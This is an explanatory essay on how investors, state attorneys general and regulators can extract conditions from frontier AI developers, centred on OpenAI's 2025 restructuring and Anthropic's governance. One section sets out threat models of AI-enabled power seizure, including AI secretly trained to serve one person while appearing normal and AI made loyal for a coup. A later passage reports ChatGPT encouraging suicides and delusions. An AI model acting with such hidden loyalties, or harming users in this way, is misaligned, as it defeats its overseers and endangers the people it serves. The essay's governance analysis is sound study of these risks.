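# Outside bargaining power over frontier AI developers when they restructure, raise money or seek approval

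## How AI developers are owned and financed, and when outsiders can say no

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Outsiders ordinarily have little power over such a company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

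Sometimes, though, a developer needs something it cannot supply itself, such as investors' money or a regulator's consent. While it does, someone outside the company can block the plan, delay it or make it more expensive. This ability is called bargaining power, or leverage. A condition is a commitment the company makes in return for money, approval or an agreement not to oppose the plan. Most conditions protect investors or competitors. Some people hope to use the same occasions to keep a small group from gaining too much power through AI. Whether they can do so depends on how developers are financed, who votes on their boards, and who can block their plans by refusing.

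### Why developers keep returning for money

Computing is the main cost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and a company must pay for them before it knows what the model will earn. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. It has also committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the years ahead, and it must pay for much of that regardless of how much its customers use.

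OpenAI spends more than it earns. It is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and it needs outside money to cover a shortfall that large. Google and Meta can pay much of their AI bill from advertising profits, so they need investors' consent far less often.

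### The occasions on which they need consent

In an equity round, a company privately sells new shares to investors it chooses. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion this way in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that price, $11 billion buys less than 1% of the company. An investor can decline to invest for any reason, but its refusal doesn't bind other investors.

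A restructuring changes a company's legal form or its classes of ownership, and may not raise any money. The leading example is OpenAI's recapitalization of October 2025, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

A stock market listing opens a company's shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it may not sell shares until the registration takes effect. The main part of the filing is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. The SEC reviews the quality of this disclosure but does not judge the merit of the offering, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. The SEC can therefore delay a listing if the company explains its governance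 poorly, but it cannot do so because it objects to the governance itself. Investors can raise that objection, though they may have little time. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that its shares began trading on 19 November.

In merger approval, competition authorities assess whether one company's purchase of another would substantially weaken competition. In the United States, they must go to court to stop the purchase. In a foreign investment review, governments assess whether a foreign buyer or shareholder would endanger national security. The US reviewer, an interagency committee called CFIUS, can clear a deal, clear it subject to a contract of security conditions (a mitigation agreement), or send it to the president, who can prohibit it.

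### Who owns a developer and who governs it

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders vote in proportion to their stakes to elect directors, who appoint the chief executive. Several leading AI developers depart from this model.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. But directors owe the public no enforceable duty, and only stockholders may sue over the balance. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's reported valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth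 of shares is enough.

Companies can use share classes to separate voting power from economic rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects directors through a special class of stock with almost no economic value, as its lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Conversely, Anthropic's Class N shares carry the same economic rights as its ordinary shares but no general vote, and most of their holders are strategic business partners. A supplier can therefore invest billions in a developer without having a say in electing its board.

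OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the PBC, as Stokel-Walker reports, yet it appoints and can remove all of the PBC's directors. The law treats a charity's assets as committed to its charitable purpose. But a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue if its managers sell those assets too cheaply or let the purpose lapse, and the public is too scattered to do it. The state attorney general therefore sues on the public's behalf, and can investigate a transaction or ask a court to stop it. The usual questions are whether the charity gets fair value and whether its purpose survives. This duty to protect charitable assets gave officials in California and Delaware a say over OpenAI's recapitalization. It gives them no comparable power over Anthropic, which has no charitable parent.

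### A simple model of bargaining power

Suppose an outsider asks for a condition that would cost the company an amount c. If the company refuses, the outsider may try to block or delay the deal. Let L be the company's loss if that happens, and p the company's own estimate that the outsider will act and succeed. Refusal then costs p × L on average. A company that looks only at expected cost will accept the condition when

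c < p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to restructure and a state official objects. The directors believe that losing the deal would cost the company $10 billion and that the official has a 30% chance of stopping it, so the expected loss, p × L, is $3 billion. The official asks for an independent committee that can hold back a model's release. The directors expect this to cost $1 billion in delayed sales, so they agree. If the official had instead asked for outsiders to appoint the whole board, at an expected cost of $5 billion, the directors would have refused and risked losing in court.

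The same $1 billion request fails if the circumstances change (all numbers again invented):

| Circumstances | p | L | p × L | Response to a $1bn condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | $10bn | $3bn | Accept |
| Another investor offers money without the restructuring | 30% | $2bn | $0.6bn | Refuse |
| The official turns out to have no staff for a lawsuit | 5% | $10bn | $0.5bn | Refuse |
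| The deal has closed | Any | $0 | $0 | Refuse |

L is smaller when the developer has a good alternative. By late October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A single investor who held out for a safety condition that month could have done it little harm, even with the computing bills to come. OpenAI looked weaker, having cut the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion and raised about $11 billion by 6 November, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026). But even a company short of money can replace one investor with another. For L to be large, investors have to hold out together, or the outsider has to control something that nobody else can provide, such as an attorney general's non-objection.

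The case of MPower Financing, a PBC outside the AI industry that helps international students pay for their education, shows how much a financier can get when a company cannot replace it. MPower failed to raise equity in late 2024 and faced a debt covenant that required $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, two existing lenders supplied the cash. In return, they got the right to name a majority of the board, vetoes over new shares, mergers and the hiring of managers, and an option to raise their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed the suit, holding that PBC directors do not have to get the best price in a sale of control. The law protects their decision if it is informed and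 disinterested and at least someone of sound judgment would approve it. PBC status did not stop the lenders from gaining control, and it made the transfer harder to challenge.

p falls when the company doubts that an outsider will carry out its threat. Blocking a deal also hurts the outsider, and the company knows this. An investor who walks away gives up its share of the profits, and an official who sues may lose in court or lose the state a large employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors could price the risk of AI but more often price the speed of its development. Directors who share that view will put p close to zero when a fund demands slower development, even if the fund's managers are sincere.

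L falls to zero at closing, when the transaction takes legal effect, because the company then has the money or the new legal form and the outsider has nothing left to withhold. But CFIUS can reopen a deal that it never cleared, and competition authorities can sue to undo a merger years later. L also rises again if the developer needs another funding round the next year. Otherwise, the outsider has to rely on whatever enforcement terms it wrote into the agreement.

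The model omits the fact that the people who decide whether to accept a condition are also the ones who estimate c. Directors will readily make a promise they never expect to have to keep, because they estimate c as close to zero. A founder who would lose control may refuse a condition that would do the company very little harm.

### What concentrated power means

Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain control of a company, a market or a state, and others can no longer check that control. A large market share is not enough. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the extreme case more strictly. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

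Insiders might direct a company's AI without any checks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how an executive and a few trusted researchers could get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually turn it to their own ends. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot, but a group with a large AI workforce may need almost none. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that developers could secretly train a system to serve one person while behaving normally. The system could then pass that loyalty on to its successors until governments and armies depend on them.

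A company might also outgrow its rivals and regulators. If AI systems come to do AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and the leading developer could pull far enough ahead to hold a temporary monopoly. 80,000 Hours calls this speculative and gives reasons why it may not happen. Even without such runaway growth, officials have less reason to refuse AI companies anything once those companies pay most of the government's taxes. Barnett lists the companies' political influence as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but considers it reversible, unlike society's dependence on AI, which would be difficult to undo.

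The third route starts in government. A head of state could commandeer a developer's systems by law or by force, or have military AI trained to obey one person instead of the constitution. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Loyal AI systems could replace those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists people already in political power, along with foreign enemies and company staff, among those who might seize control of military AI.

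A condition aimed at one of these dangers can make another worse, depending on who receives the power that the company gives up. More government oversight of a developer, for example, makes a takeover by its executives harder, but 80,000 Hours concedes that it could make a takeover by officials easier.

### Two kinds of condition, and how long each chance lasts

A structural condition changes who owns, votes or decides, such as a rule that a nonprofit appoints the board. A conduct condition requires or forbids behaviour, such as testing every model before release. Conduct conditions need continuing supervision, because outsiders who cannot see the tests have little reason to rely on a promise to run them. Structural conditions need less supervision, because whoever receives the votes can use them without asking the attorney general or investor who negotiated the change. A committee with authority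 to halt a release is structural in form, but it still depends on staff to tell it what the model can do.

Structural conditions have their own weaknesses. Under the original terms of Anthropic's trust, as Morley and colleagues describe them, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A board with legal authority may also be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Staff revolted and investors applied pressure, and by 21 November Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

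The table shows who can refuse at each kind of moment and for how long. The periods for mergers and foreign investment come from US law.

| Moment | Who can say no | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Equity round | Each investor, for its own money; existing shareholders, if they hold veto rights | Until they sign; again at the next round |
| Restructuring that involves a charity | State attorneys general, through the courts | Until they state that they do not object; no general deadline |
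| Stock market listing | The SEC, on disclosure only; investors, by not buying | The SEC until the registration takes effect; investors until they commit to buy |
| Merger | Competition authorities, through the courts | Usually 30 days from filing; longer if they demand more information |
| Foreign investment | The president, after review by CFIUS | Usually up to 105 days: 45 for review, 45 for investigation, 15 for the president |

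## Four views on what these moments can achieve

An attorney general or investor who can refuse approval or money still has to decide what to ask for, and people who follow the industry disagree about whether asking does any good. Most of the argument grew out of OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 the company announced that a public benefit corporation would run its business, while the nonprofit that then controlled it would keep shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings. Academics, former employees, charities and OpenAI's lawyers wrote to them. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead subject to 20 conditions.

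Some participants think these moments are rare and that outsiders should get all they can from them. Others think the resulting conditions restrain nobody. A third view favors ignoring these moments and passing laws that bind every company. The companies argue for leaving control with the people who founded the mission and letting investors in on those terms.

### Use the moment

A company will give up control only while it needs something in return. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) makes the legal version of this argument. Its signatories asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring outright. They include former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart.

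Their reasoning starts from OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to that purpose, but a public benefit corporation's directors owe the public no such duty. The attorneys general therefore have authority over OpenAI's technology only to the extent that the nonprofit controls the company. If the nonprofit gave up control, they would lose that authority and have nothing to bargain with the next time.

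The signatories also denied that money could make up for the loss. They compared the plan to a nonprofit, set up to make nuclear technology safe, selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. OpenAI's nonprofit could in principle spend the proceeds on influence over AI, but it could no longer buy as much influence as it already had. OpenAI's later growth supports this argument. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024 and reportedly at $1.25 trillion two years later, so a 1% stake came to cost about eight times as much.

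After OpenAI promised to keep the nonprofit in control, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained in another letter in May why votes alone would not be enough. A director elected by the nonprofit to the company's board would be legally required to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, and in some hard case might conclude that returns must come first. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would have the same duty, face the same facts and perhaps have to reach the same decision. The public could not count on the courts either. Only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission, and Not for Private Gain knew of no reported case in more than a decade in which they had enforced it.

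The May letter therefore asked for mostly structural changes to the company's founding documents. Under its proposal, the documents would put the mission above every other interest. Either the nonprofit would have the power to dismiss directors and executives, or some other body would enforce the mission as independently as the attorneys general do.

Other campaigners, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, instead used their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to ask Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and move them to independent charities. The petition's model was California in the 1990s, when regulators made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those cases relied on a statute about health facilities, and that the nonprofit itself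 was not converting.

Fred Blackwell, whose San Francisco Foundation helps lead the California campaign, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the campaign did not oppose conversions in principle. It wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent body to hold them. That would be a sensible aim if the main danger were the loss of charitable money, but it does much less about concentrated power, because a rich charity with no votes at OpenAI has no say in who uses OpenAI's systems or for what.

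In its summary *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends putting safeguards in place before AI systems can meaningfully help a small group seize power. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the strongest systems, even powerful leaders have reason to accept limits on everyone, because those limits might protect them from someone else. A leader who is already far ahead has less to gain from such limits.

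Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. But it argues that some, such as government oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that others become harder to drop once they work well and people understand the reasons for them. It adds that some leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. Forethought wants governments to impose the safeguards through procurement terms, regulation and legislation, so its case for acting early does not depend on corporate restructurings. That case supports using restructurings only if they come sooner than the alternatives.

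Investors can use these moments as well. OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that its recent investments were conditional on changes to its structure. According to a court filing quoted in *An Open Letter*, some investors could demand their money back with interest if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. The officials were therefore bargaining against terms that investors had already won when OpenAI raised money, and those terms pushed the company in the opposite direction. Anyone who expects funding rounds to restrain AI companies has to explain why investors would ask for restraint.

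Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Both judgements are reasonable, because they use different baselines. The officials won a good deal compared with what OpenAI first proposed, but the public lost the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, both part of the structure OpenAI had had since 2019. The December plan is the better baseline for measuring what the officials' bargaining power achieved, since it is the closest thing to a record of what the company would have done unopposed. It may overstate their achievement if OpenAI opened with more than it expected to get.

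### The conditions are mostly paper

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, responded to the same deal by calling for the nonprofit's dissolution. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, issued the day OpenAI announced it had completed the restructuring, he accepted that the nonprofit formally controlled the company but denied that it would ever use that control. He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had controlled the business since the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and plenty of evidence that the business had controlled the nonprofit. He expected the OpenAI Foundation to behave like an ordinary corporate foundation, which does some good work but never acts against the company's commercial interests.

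The California petitioners wrote that in 2023 people with a financial interest in OpenAI overturned the decision of a board that was doing its duty, and concluded that the board's legal powers were worth little. OpenAI told Bonta that virtually all of its employees had backed Altman, that there was no reason to doubt their sincerity, and that the nonprofit had come out stronger, with five new independent directors within months and a tighter policy on conflicts of interest. In both accounts, the board could not enforce its decision, and a condition that gives a board more legal rights does not fix that.

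Critics expect the nonprofit's powers to go unused mainly because its board overlaps with the company's. Nearly all the people who are supposed to supervise the company for the nonprofit also run it for its shareholders. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the deal, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors stayed off the company's board, and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but missed its purpose. Supporters of the deal had seen the same risk. Not for Private Gain warned in November 2025 that if the directors who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless".

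Weissman went further, arguing that the arrangement makes the company's leaders less accountable than they would have been in an ordinary corporation. Shareholders can normally threaten to replace a board, but at OpenAI they need a two-thirds vote to remove a director, and the Foundation owns 26% of the shares. If the Foundation votes with management, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal. The Foundation would keep its authority even if it sold its shares, because its right to appoint directors comes from a separate class of governance stock (Fortune, 2026). A nonprofit that cared only about the mission could use this insulation to resist investors, but if the nonprofit does what executives want, the insulation protects them from investors and everyone else.

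Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want such an arrangement. Not for Private Gain cited a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Three months later, OpenAI publicly agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. If the report was right, at least part of what the officials obtained was easy for the company to concede, and the company also got their approval.

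The critics also object to this approval because it helped OpenAI defend a restructuring that had been legally doubtful before October 2025. The company could now point to two attorneys general who had examined the restructuring and chosen not to object. Some early supporters of a negotiated outcome have since moved towards Weissman's position. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that the San Francisco Foundation helps lead, first commended Bonta for listening, though the foundation's *News Round-Up* recorded its worries about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the coalition was urging him to revisit the deal because of evidence that had come out in Musk's lawsuit.

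The critics' case is strongest on independence and weaker on enforcement. Bonta's office has confirmed to Fortune that it is investigating OpenAI, which at least shows that the state kept paying attention after the deal closed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, has also testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. Weissman's remedy is to dissolve the nonprofit and give away its assets. That would take an attorney general willing to fight OpenAI in court over far more than any single condition, and Weissman thinks that willingness is missing.

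### Pass laws that bind every company

An agreement with OpenAI binds only OpenAI. Its rivals can still do what it promised not to do, and they may gain from its restraint. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to preventing human extinction. It argues that if OpenAI shut down tomorrow, another company or country would carry on, so a plan that needs Altman's agreement is aimed at the wrong person.

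The argument applies only partly to concentrated power. A safeguard at one developer would not stop a rival's executives from misusing their own systems, but it could stop executives at the company that adopted it. If that company turns out to be the leader, their misuse may matter most. A condition on one firm can therefore be worth having even when the others refuse it, provided officials chose the firm that ends up leading, which they have no way to ensure. The attorneys general had a say over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and that is no guide to which developer will be ahead in five years.

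The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) examines "aligned structuring", in which a startup gives mission-minded outsiders a part in its decisions, and asks whether governments should encourage such arrangements, require them, or step in when a company weakens them. Weiss is sceptical that these arrangements will protect the public, because the outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to entrepreneurs and investors. This conclusion applies to Anthropic's trust as much as to OpenAI's nonprofit, and it weakens one of the main alternatives to statutes, though it is not yet an argument for statutes themselves.

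Legislators also work more openly than negotiators. OpenAI and the attorneys general negotiated in private, and parts of the result are still unpublished. Not for Private Gain complained that the September 2024 document defining the safety committee's powers was not public, and that OpenAI had not disclosed how many extra shares the Foundation would receive if the company's share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a promise they haven't read. Anyone can read a statute, and a court's ruling on it can guide later cases.

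Laws can bind governments as well as companies. Forethought wants rules that bar government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. OpenAI has no power to grant either in return for being allowed to restructure. If the greatest danger comes from a head of state, an agreement with a company covers only what the company sells to the government.

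California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers an early comparison between a statute and a company's voluntary commitments. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy that law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks this framework, but the penalties cover fewer promises than the company made in its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The new document says that OpenAI may seek input from outside testers, whereas the older one commits it to working with them. The new document also mostly covers models released to others, leaving out many of the internal uses that the older one includes. That omission is serious for anyone worried about concentrated power, because executives who wanted to misuse a system would not need to release it.

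Legislators are not in a much stronger bargaining position than attorneys general, because a company that can frighten an official out of imposing one condition can also frighten a legislature that is considering many. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, says that Delaware changed its corporate law in favour of insiders after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies' legal homes elsewhere. *An Open Letter* accused OpenAI of supporting AI regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.

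Bargaining and law also overlap. The attorneys general were applying a general law that protects charitable assets, which happened to cover only one leading developer. A legislature could extend similar authority to every frontier developer, for example by requiring public consent before any of them changes who controls it. Officials would then have a chance to bargain with every company, but all the doubts about how they use such chances would apply more widely too.

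### Leave control with the mission's founders

OpenAI made the opposite case in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta. The lawyers wrote that AGI needs enormous amounts of computing, which donations could never have paid for. OpenAI had concluded this by 2018, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm with capped returns under the nonprofit's control. By 2025 its rivals were spending far more. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its structure did not offer them ordinary shares.

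The lawyers concluded from this that if the developer with a charitable mission ran short of money, AGI might end up "consolidated in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities" with no such mission. On this account, outside conditions that deter investors make the concentration of power worse, and it is safer to let the company raise capital while the nonprofit keeps control. The nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time, and the company would need the nonprofit's consent to be sold or to change its mission. The lawyers compared this arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation's control of the company that makes the Firefox browser.

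*An Open Letter* had anticipated the argument about rivals a month earlier. That argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do. The signatories doubted this, citing reports that the company had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. They argued that OpenAI's legal duty to the public was what most distinguished it from its rivals, and that it was asking to be freed from that duty in order to beat them. If the goal was for an American company to build AGI before a Chinese one, they argued, OpenAI could help another American developer. Its charter commits it to do this if a careful project that shares its values gets close to AGI first.

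The signatories also asked which part of the old structure had deterred investors. OpenAI had complained about the profit caps but had never explained why it also needed to end the nonprofit's control. Later events suggest the caps were the bigger obstacle. OpenAI removed them, kept the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, and went on raising billions. Anthropic raised its $141 billion even though its trust elects directors to the board. Investors seem willing to accept unusual control arrangements as long as their profits are uncapped. This weakens the claim that conditions on control deprive a company of capital, but leaves the claim about profit limits largely intact.

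Anthropic's leaders say the company's structure protects its mission. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told TIME in 2024 that the company's "checks and balances" made a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely there. Its Class N shares follow the same reasoning, since they let the company raise money without giving the new investors a general vote.

Investors' advocates object to this. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever used to own. In all three, investors supplied the capital while a separate group decided how much profit to give up for a social mission. Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned about shareholders, but their description should also trouble people who worry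 about concentrated power. Whatever their intentions, guardians who choose their own successors and answer to no one outside are a small group with unchecked power.

The effect on concentrated power depends largely on who the guardians are. Zuckerberg holds more than 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Americans for Financial Reform, so no combination of other shareholders can remove him. A trust whose members own no shares and can replace directors may restrain a founder as well as investors. Founders and guardians who really are independent therefore have nearly opposite effects on concentrated power, but the companies argue as if the two were interchangeable because both limit shareholders' influence.

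### Five questions on which they part

OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 is the best evidence that attorneys general can credibly say no to a developer. Its lawyers wrote that the board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The report about a takeover defence is evidence against this. Board minutes or early drafts of the agreements would help to settle the question. If they show that managers fought a term and then gave way, people who think the conditions exist only on paper should accept that the officials had real power. Campaigners should claim less if managers proposed the term themselves. A funding round in which several investors held out together for limits on executives' power, and got them, would show that investors can credibly say no too. The investors' terms that OpenAI and its critics described in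 2025 instead weakened the mission's control over the company.

Whether conditions hold after closing will become clear only when keeping one would hurt the company's business. Kolter testified that the safety committee met no pushback when it used its authority. The company may respect the committee, or the delays may have done it little harm. A decision to hold back a valuable model over the chief executive's objection would be strong evidence against Weissman's view. If an attorney general found a serious breach and did nothing, the campaigners would have to give up much of their case. Supporters of legislation face the same test, since an unenforced statute is no better than an unenforced agreement. They should reconsider if companies keep writing weaker promises for the regulator than they make voluntarily.

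The four sides also disagree about who gains control when a developer raises money. OpenAI says nobody does, because the nonprofit keeps its powers. Weissman thinks the executives do, and the California petitioners thought investors would. The answer may stay unclear for years if the nonprofit, executives and investors all want the same thing, because an organisation chart doesn't show who would prevail in a dispute. An actual dispute would reveal more, and so would a stock market listing. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the safety committee's rights would both survive a listing. Defenders of founder control should change their minds if the guardians lose their powers as the company raises money, or use them mainly to keep executives in their jobs.

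The people with bargaining power may also have interests of their own. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI dwelt on grants and partnerships in California, including work with local universities, journalists and youth programmes. An elected state official has obvious reasons to value these, while most of the people whom a safer or less powerful OpenAI would protect live and vote elsewhere. The petitioners, who wanted the assets to go to charities, included charities and foundations. Musk was running a rival company when he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, and he later asked California for permission to sue on the public's behalf, which the state refused. The best evidence on motives would be a record of what the negotiators gave up and what they got in return. The case for general law would be much stronger if officials dropped demands about control in return for local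 spending, and weaker if they turned down such offers.

The last question is whether the conditions address concentrated power at all. Most of the debate about OpenAI has been about charity law and safety, and a condition can serve both without limiting what insiders do with the company's systems. For example, the power to halt a release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but the company still has the model, and nobody outside does while the halt lasts. Forethought, by contrast, wants developers to share capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself. OpenAI also gave up the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, the two parts of its old structure that dealt most directly with who would hold the resulting wealth and power. Campaigners could answer this objection by pointing to a condition that lets someone the executives don't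 control see how they use their most capable systems and stop them.

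## How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI published its preferred restructuring plan in December 2024 and signed the terms in October 2025. Between those dates, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Comparing the plan with the signed terms is the best available way to find out what an AI developer will give up when an official might block its plans.

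### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

OpenAI (2024) recalled that when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. It offered investors and employees a capped share of the profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who opposed the restructuring, put the cap at 100 times the money invested. OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never pay them anything.

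The nonprofit's board managed the whole business, but by 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity. Its main financial interest was the profit above the caps on investors' returns. That would be worth an enormous amount, but only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

The December 2024 plan would have ended both the caps and the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's stated reason was that large investors wanted ordinary shares, but that was mainly a reason to end the caps.

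### Investors set a deadline

By then OpenAI had already raised $6.6 billion, in October 2024, on the understanding that it would restructure. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. They would also get 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* If that was a simple annual rate, OpenAI would have owed them about $7.8 billion by October 2026.

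On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI's for-profit arm completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances.

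OpenAI's caps were part of its economic waterfall, the order in which a company pays out its profits. So $20 billion depended on changing who received the profits. SoftBank announced no condition about who controlled the company.

Across the two rounds, $26.6 billion was at risk. That was nearly a quarter of OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2029, which stood at $115 billion at the time of the final deal.

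### The reversal of May 2025

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round. California then wrote to OpenAI about the restructuring and the value of its assets, and The Markup (2025) reported that the state wanted an answer by 8 January.

Public pressure peaked in April, when about 60 groups signed the petition to Bonta in California. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that obliged him to respond. The petitioners valued OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion. The same month, more than 30 experts and former employees sent both attorneys general their 25-page open letter.

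On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control but the profit caps would still be removed. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. He also said that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank's money did not depend on ending the nonprofit's control, which was the part of the plan that OpenAI gave up.

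The nonprofit's control was still weaker than before. In its letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that the new company's directors would have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, and it offered no exception for safety.

### Six months of negotiation

Jennings's office prepared for a dispute about value as well as control by hiring the investment bank Moelis and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman to support Owen Lefkon, the state official who led the talks. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes at this level, and that when it does, the case usually concerns a nonprofit hospital (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025).

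In September both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to release AI safely and that they would enforce this duty. The same month, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the new company's charter would make the mission guide its safety decisions (*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025).

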